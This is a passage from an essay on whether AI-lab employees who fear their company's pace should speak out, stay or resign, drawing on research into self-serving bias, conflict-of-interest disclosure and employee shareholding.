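I think this is the strongest reason for an employee who opposes her company's strategy to say so publicly. She doesn't have to reveal the company's secrets, but she shouldn't let her reputation lead people to believe something she thinks is false. If she thinks no developer should be building these systems at the present pace, she should say so where people who know she works there will see it. She should also say which subjects she has agreed not to discuss, or people may take her silence about them for approval. If the company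 wants to use her name to reassure customers or legislators, she should refuse unless it also reports her view.

Carlsmith did much of this when he joined Anthropic, and Hubinger and Marks did it while working there. An unknown engineer lends the company very little credibility and has less to correct. She still owes a frank answer to friends who are thinking of applying and may follow her example.

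Such candour can also help the company. A developer seems honest when its staff openly say they are frightened, and some sceptics suspect that warnings about extinction are meant to make the products sound powerful. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, insisted that he and his colleagues really are scared, and wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. I see no reason to doubt him. But if the company carries on as before, his honesty mainly improves its reputation, and he should consider that when deciding how long to stay.

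### Whether leaving removes the people who restrain a company

Defenders of staying argue that if everyone who worries about AI resigns, only people who don't worry will be left to build it. Imagine a developer with 100 senior researchers, 30 of whom want it to slow down. If 20 of those 30 resign and one in ten of their replacements shares their view, the number who want it to slow down falls to 12. The next time managers propose to shorten a safety test, fewer people will object, and the managers will have less reason to fear that objectors will quit.

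Critics answer that those 30 may not have been restraining the company. Hirschman described how the Johnson administration tolerated officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Once these officials were known as doubters, their colleagues could predict and discount their objections, while the administration could tell itself that it had heard both sides. A developer could treat its worried researchers the same way. If 30 people have complained for two years and none has resigned, managers may reasonably expect them to put up with the next compromise too.

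The departures of 2026 give some support to the critics. Coxon's resignation seems to have made the people who stayed more outspoken, and the possibility that colleagues would leave strengthened the employees who tried to influence Brockman. People can also keep organising after they leave. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff after Coxon resigned. She invited employees to consider leaving and asked those who stayed to think about "how to use your leverage". David Robinson left OpenAI's safety systems team in late September and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

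But people who resign as Coxon did need people like Hubinger and Marks to confirm what they say from inside. If Hubinger and Marks had already resigned, the public would have heard from three former employees, and the company could have said that none of the three knew what was happening there anymore. A movement for restraint probably does best with some people leaving and others staying, so the engineer can't decide just by asking whether leaving or staying is better in general. She has to consider what her own departure would add, and it would add less if ten people had resigned the week before.

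The effect of her leaving also depends on her job. If she heads a safeguards team, the company loses both her arguments for caution and the daily work that made its models safer. If she is a pretraining researcher, it loses her objections but also some of its speed, so her departure makes it less restrained only if her arguments slowed it down more than her work sped it up. In the earlier example, one average researcher brought progress forward by less than two hours a year, so she wouldn't have to win many arguments to outweigh that, but she would have to win some that slowed the company down.

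## How far employees can trust their own reasons for staying

An engineer who stays because her arguments slow the company down has to judge how much they slow it. She has a motive to overestimate the effect, because a large one would justify keeping her salary, shares, prestige and friends at work. The same temptation affects most of the argument for joining. To accept premise 3 she has to compare her employer with its rivals, and to accept premise 4 she has to judge her own usefulness, and she benefits financially from reaching the flattering answer in both cases.

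Someone can raise this objection without disputing any premise. Suppose a father referees his daughter's football match and awards her team a penalty. There may have been a foul, but a spectator who was looking the other way learns little from the decision, since the father might have awarded the penalty anyway. In the same way, the engineer's employer may be better than its rivals even if she has poor grounds for believing it.

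An employee's decision to stay is weaker evidence that staying is right if she would probably have made it even if staying were wrong. Suppose she has a 95 per cent chance of deciding to stay if staying is right, and an 80 per cent chance if it is wrong. A friend who was 50 per cent confident beforehand that staying is right should become only 54 per cent confident if she decides to stay. If she decides to leave, he should be 80 per cent confident that leaving is right. If she had only a 20 per cent chance of deciding to stay when staying is wrong, her decision to stay would raise his confidence to 83 per cent. She can make the same calculation about her own decision, but she can't find the right probabilities by introspection.

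### What happens when people take a side

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students argue in pairs over a road accident. One student played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a reward for guessing well. They then had half an hour to settle, and lost money to legal fees every five minutes. Among pairs who got no further help, the motorcyclist's guess averaged about $21,800 more than the driver's, although the judge had awarded only $30,560. Of these pairs, 35 per cent failed to settle.

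In an earlier experiment by the same three researchers and Colin Camerer, some people learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, while others learned it only after reading the evidence and making their guesses (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Those who knew their side from the start settled less often, apparently because they had read the evidence with their own case in mind. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. They considered the replication successful, but their Bayesian analysis favoured a model with no effect, so the size of the original result is doubtful.

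Inside knowledge and professional experience may not protect an employee from self-serving judgement. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that giving negotiators more background about a dispute made their judgements more self-serving. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports the same bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Stark and Milyavsky, in their study of 468 law students, say that earlier research found it among lawyers too.

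Auditors are a closer comparison for safety staff, since both judge the organisations that pay them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five ambiguous accounting problems to 139 auditors at a large firm. The half who imagined that the company under review had hired them approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. These auditors had reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the title on their consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias.

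The same researchers then paid members of the public to advise the buyer or the seller of an imaginary company. Each adviser also gave an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter saw, and earned more if it was close to a panel of experts' figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers believed that their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

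Moore and colleagues found that advisers who profited from their client's success were not significantly more biased than those on a fixed fee. They suggest that people who profit from taking a side can easily explain their choice by the money, so they don't have to change their beliefs as well. If that is right, an engineer who admits she works at an AI developer for the salary may find it easier to keep believing the company is dangerous than a colleague who joined for the mission.

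These experiments can't show how biased Anthropic's staff are. The advisers had only a few dollars at stake, so the weak effect of money on them is poor evidence of how shares worth millions affect employees. The researchers also assigned people to sides at random, whereas many people join Anthropic because they already think well of it, so their good opinion isn't in itself a sign of bias. But an employee holds her role for years and gets less correction than a litigant does. Babcock and colleagues doubted that litigants learn much from losing, because they can blame the judge, and an employee who underestimates the risk of extinction may never get a result that shows her mistake.

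### Why admitting a conflict of interest isn't enough

Carlsmith told his readers that his shares and salary might distort his views. This kind of disclosure, which professions often rely on, can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argue that people don't discount biased advice enough even when they know about the bias, and that disclosure can make advisers feel free to exaggerate. In their experiment, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When these advisers disclosed this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised earned less.

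*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) also describes how disclosing a conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow bad advice. Advisers recommended one of two lotteries, and some gained only if the other person chose the worse one. When these advisers disclosed their incentive, 81 per cent of people followed the bad advice, compared with 52 per cent when they didn't. People trusted the advice less after disclosure, but refusing it now felt like calling the adviser corrupt. They resisted better if they could choose in private or had time to think. A friend who asks the engineer whether to apply to her company should therefore wait until he has gone home to decide.

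Laboratory studies disagree about how well disclosing a conflict of interest works. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) suggests that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most worried employees of AI companies are probably sincere, so neither they nor their listeners can tell how much to discount their reasons for staying. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals often don't notice how compromised they have become.

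### The dispute over shares

One reader of Carlsmith's essay asked why he was comfortable accepting Anthropic shares. The reader thought that anyone evaluating Claude's character should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe. The reader worried less about other AI investments, because employees have much more influence over their own company's value than over other companies'.

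Carlsmith agreed that shares create a real conflict, since they could distort what an employee believes or lead her to prefer what is good for shareholders even when she sees the truth. But he wouldn't casually turn down so much money. He wanted some of it to give away and some for his family, his security and his own projects, and he openly gave weight to both kinds of reason. He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. If only safety staff gave up their shares and got no extra cash in return, researchers who care about money might choose capabilities jobs instead. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider if his role or the situation changed, but he didn't name a date or a specific event that would make him do so.

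An Anthropic employee said that owning shares hardly affected his decisions, and that he didn't notice the shares influencing him when he argued inside the company for commercially costly measures. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders needn't believe him, and named influences he thought were far stronger, including his social circle, a secure high-status job and the wish not to hurt people's feelings.

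He may well be right about arguing. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares and opposes a training run, and that delaying it would cut the share price by 5 per cent. If her objection has a 1 per cent chance of causing the delay, objecting costs her an expected $1,000. But if she resigns before another $1 million of shares become hers, she loses that money for certain. So money could have no effect on what she says in meetings and still affect whether she stays.

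Another reader recalled the claim that people are biased more by friends and colleagues who all believe something than by owning shares. The adviser experiments give this some support, since taking a side mattered more than how people earned their fee. The reader concluded that employees should refuse shares and plan how to resist the opinions of the people around them. That seems right, because shares can still bias employees even if the people around them bias them more.

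One argument for keeping shares doesn't assume that employees are immune to the bias shares create. An employee who owns shares speaks against her own interest when she calls for a costly delay, and this may persuade colleagues who also own them. It is less likely to persuade outsiders who already suspect that talk of extinction is a sales pitch.

This exchange took place a year before Anthropic's stock-market listing, when staff could sell shares only on occasions the company arranged. The shares now have a public price, and when they rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, someone who had started the day with $2 million of them gained $318,000. An employee can now see how a delay affects the share price. Once any restrictions that followed the listing end, she will also find it easier to sell, and so will have less excuse for keeping a large holding. But if she learns something alarming and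 secret about a model, insider-trading law now generally bars her from selling until the public knows it too. To be free of the conflict when it matters, she has to schedule her sales while she knows nothing of that kind.

Giving shares to charity can leave much of an employee's conflict of interest in place. An Anthropic employee explained that relatively early staff could pledge up to half their shares to charity, and the company would add three for each one pledged. Someone with 100 shares who pledged 50 would keep 50 and send 200 to charity. If she cares about those charities as much as about herself, she now has as much reason to want a high share price as if she owned 250 shares. Zarkesh saw how altruism could make it easier to justify compromises that kept Anthropic ahead, and a matched donation could add to that problem. Refusing the shares, or selling them soon and donating the cash,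 reduces the conflict more.

### Principles for people who may be wrong

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, proposes rules in *Principles for the AGI Race* for people who can't be sure of their own judgement. He argues that people who choose whatever seems to have the best consequences don't account for how their picture of the world may be wrong or their thinking corrupted. There were plausible arguments of that kind for joining the Manhattan Project and for bombing Japan. He prefers rules that would be good for anyone in a similar position to follow, including people who have misjudged their position.

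One of his rules is not to impose a significant risk on others without a large margin of benefit, to allow for errors in the calculation. He considers a benefit 1.1 times the harm too small, and suggests that 10 times might be enough for someone confident that their estimate isn't off by a factor of ten. The pretraining researcher in the earlier example prevented 1.1 deaths for each one she caused, which is the margin he rejects. The interpretability researcher prevented 4.5, which falls between his two figures.

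He also wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in dangerous decisions. He wouldn't exclude anyone for caring about safety, but he thinks people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe can't be trusted to judge its risks critically. Anyone who is racing should write down what would make her stop, such as having a comfortable lead or finding that the rival has become less threatening. An employee should also watch for signs that she can no longer keep to her principles, such as managers hiding important information from her or nobody correcting bad decisions. If she sees such signs, he thinks the safest default is to leave.

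Saunders's time at OpenAI shows that speaking up can help, but only to a degree. A draft of the company's safety framework defined a "critical" level of danger but did not say whether OpenAI would release a model that reached it. A senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such models unless the company could reduce the risk, and they got it. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers.

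Signs that an employee should leave are easy to misread, because someone who keeps losing arguments may feel shut out even when her managers are right. Strict rules about when to leave will therefore make some people leave good employers. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a company becomes a place an engineer ought to leave. If it does, her unaided judgement would detect this 20 per cent of the time, while a crude rule would detect it 70 per cent of the time. If the company stays good, her own judgement would still make her leave 2 per cent of the time, and the rule would make her leave 15 per cent of the time.

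| | Chance she wrongly stays | Chance she wrongly leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her own judgement | 16% | 1.6% |
| A crude rule | 6% | 12% |

The two methods lead to about the same number of mistakes, so the better one depends on which mistake is worse. If an employee is a pretraining researcher, wrongly staying probably does more harm. Wrongly leaving may do more harm if she runs a safeguards team, which would give her reason to write looser conditions.

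### A leaving condition that can fail

"I'll leave if Anthropic stops taking safety seriously" is nearly useless as a condition, since the company will always be doing something about safety. Suppose that the engineer joins in December 2026 partly because she expects Anthropic to help bring about a shared limit on training. She could write:

> On 31 March 2027 I will check whether Anthropic has published a measure that outsiders can calculate, and the value at which the company would stop training more capable models if OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same. If it hasn't, I will give notice by 30 April. An essay in favour of pacing or a private assurance doesn't count. If a law prevents publication, I may postpone the check once, by 60 days.

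This gives Rotblat's test, whether one's reason for joining still holds, a deadline. It uses only public facts, so a friend outside the industry can decide whether Anthropic has passed. It could also make the employee leave for a bad reason, for example if the company were about to publish in May. She has to accept some risk of that to get a condition she can't argue her way around.

An employee who had promised to leave if Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause would have had to resign in February 2026. She might instead have decided that the new policy was better overall. She may have been right, but she would have reached that view just when it let her keep her job. A sensible compromise is to let her break the promise only if an adviser she chose beforehand agrees.

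An employee should write down her condition for staying before she starts work. In one bargaining experiment, people who read the evidence before learning their side were more likely to settle. Saunders was likewise glad he had written out his principles before reading Anthropic's position on the California safety bill, because he could then see clearly where the two conflicted.

Fixed dates for reviewing the decision to stay help an employee respond to changes she didn't foresee. Before each review, she could write the strongest case for leaving. Babcock and colleagues had students negotiate a mock lawsuit and asked some of them to list the weaknesses in their own case. Only 4 per cent of those pairs failed to settle, and the two sides' guesses of the judge's award differed by about $4,700 on average, compared with about $21,800 in the other pairs. In earlier research, telling people about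 self-serving bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents and thought they were immune.

An outside adviser is useful if he owns no shares in the company and most of the people he knows work elsewhere. Even then, Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion corrected biased advice only under nearly ideal conditions, when people heard both opinions together, knew which adviser had a conflict of interest, and could see that the conflicted adviser's advice was clearly biased. The engineer will hear her colleagues every day and her adviser perhaps twice a year, so it may help to write both sets of reasons side by side.

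Savings let an employee leave if she decides to, but they don't help her judge the company more accurately. Carlsmith's plan to live so that he could afford to leave is therefore worthwhile, though it wouldn't protect him from coming to agree with everyone around him.

### Critics have biases too

In the auditing researchers' experiment, the buyers' advisers erred as much as the sellers' advisers, but in the opposite direction. Someone who has resigned from an AI company may have given up friends and a lot of money, and will want to believe that this was necessary. A critic who works for a campaign may depend on donors who expect alarm. People who have spent years telling others never to work at a frontier developer would find it embarrassing to change their minds. One reader of Carlsmith's essay accepted that pessimists also need to guard against their friends' opinions, but thought it reasonable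 to demand more of people whose product might destroy the world.

The engineer can trust some of her beliefs more than others. Distrusting every judgement equally wouldn't tell her what to do, since leaving requires a judgement as much as staying does. She doesn't need much self-knowledge to see that she works on pretraining, or that her employer has missed a date it announced. Her belief that she slows the company down from inside deserves much less trust. She could test it by listing the decisions she thinks she changed and asking a colleague who argued against her whether he remembers them the same way.
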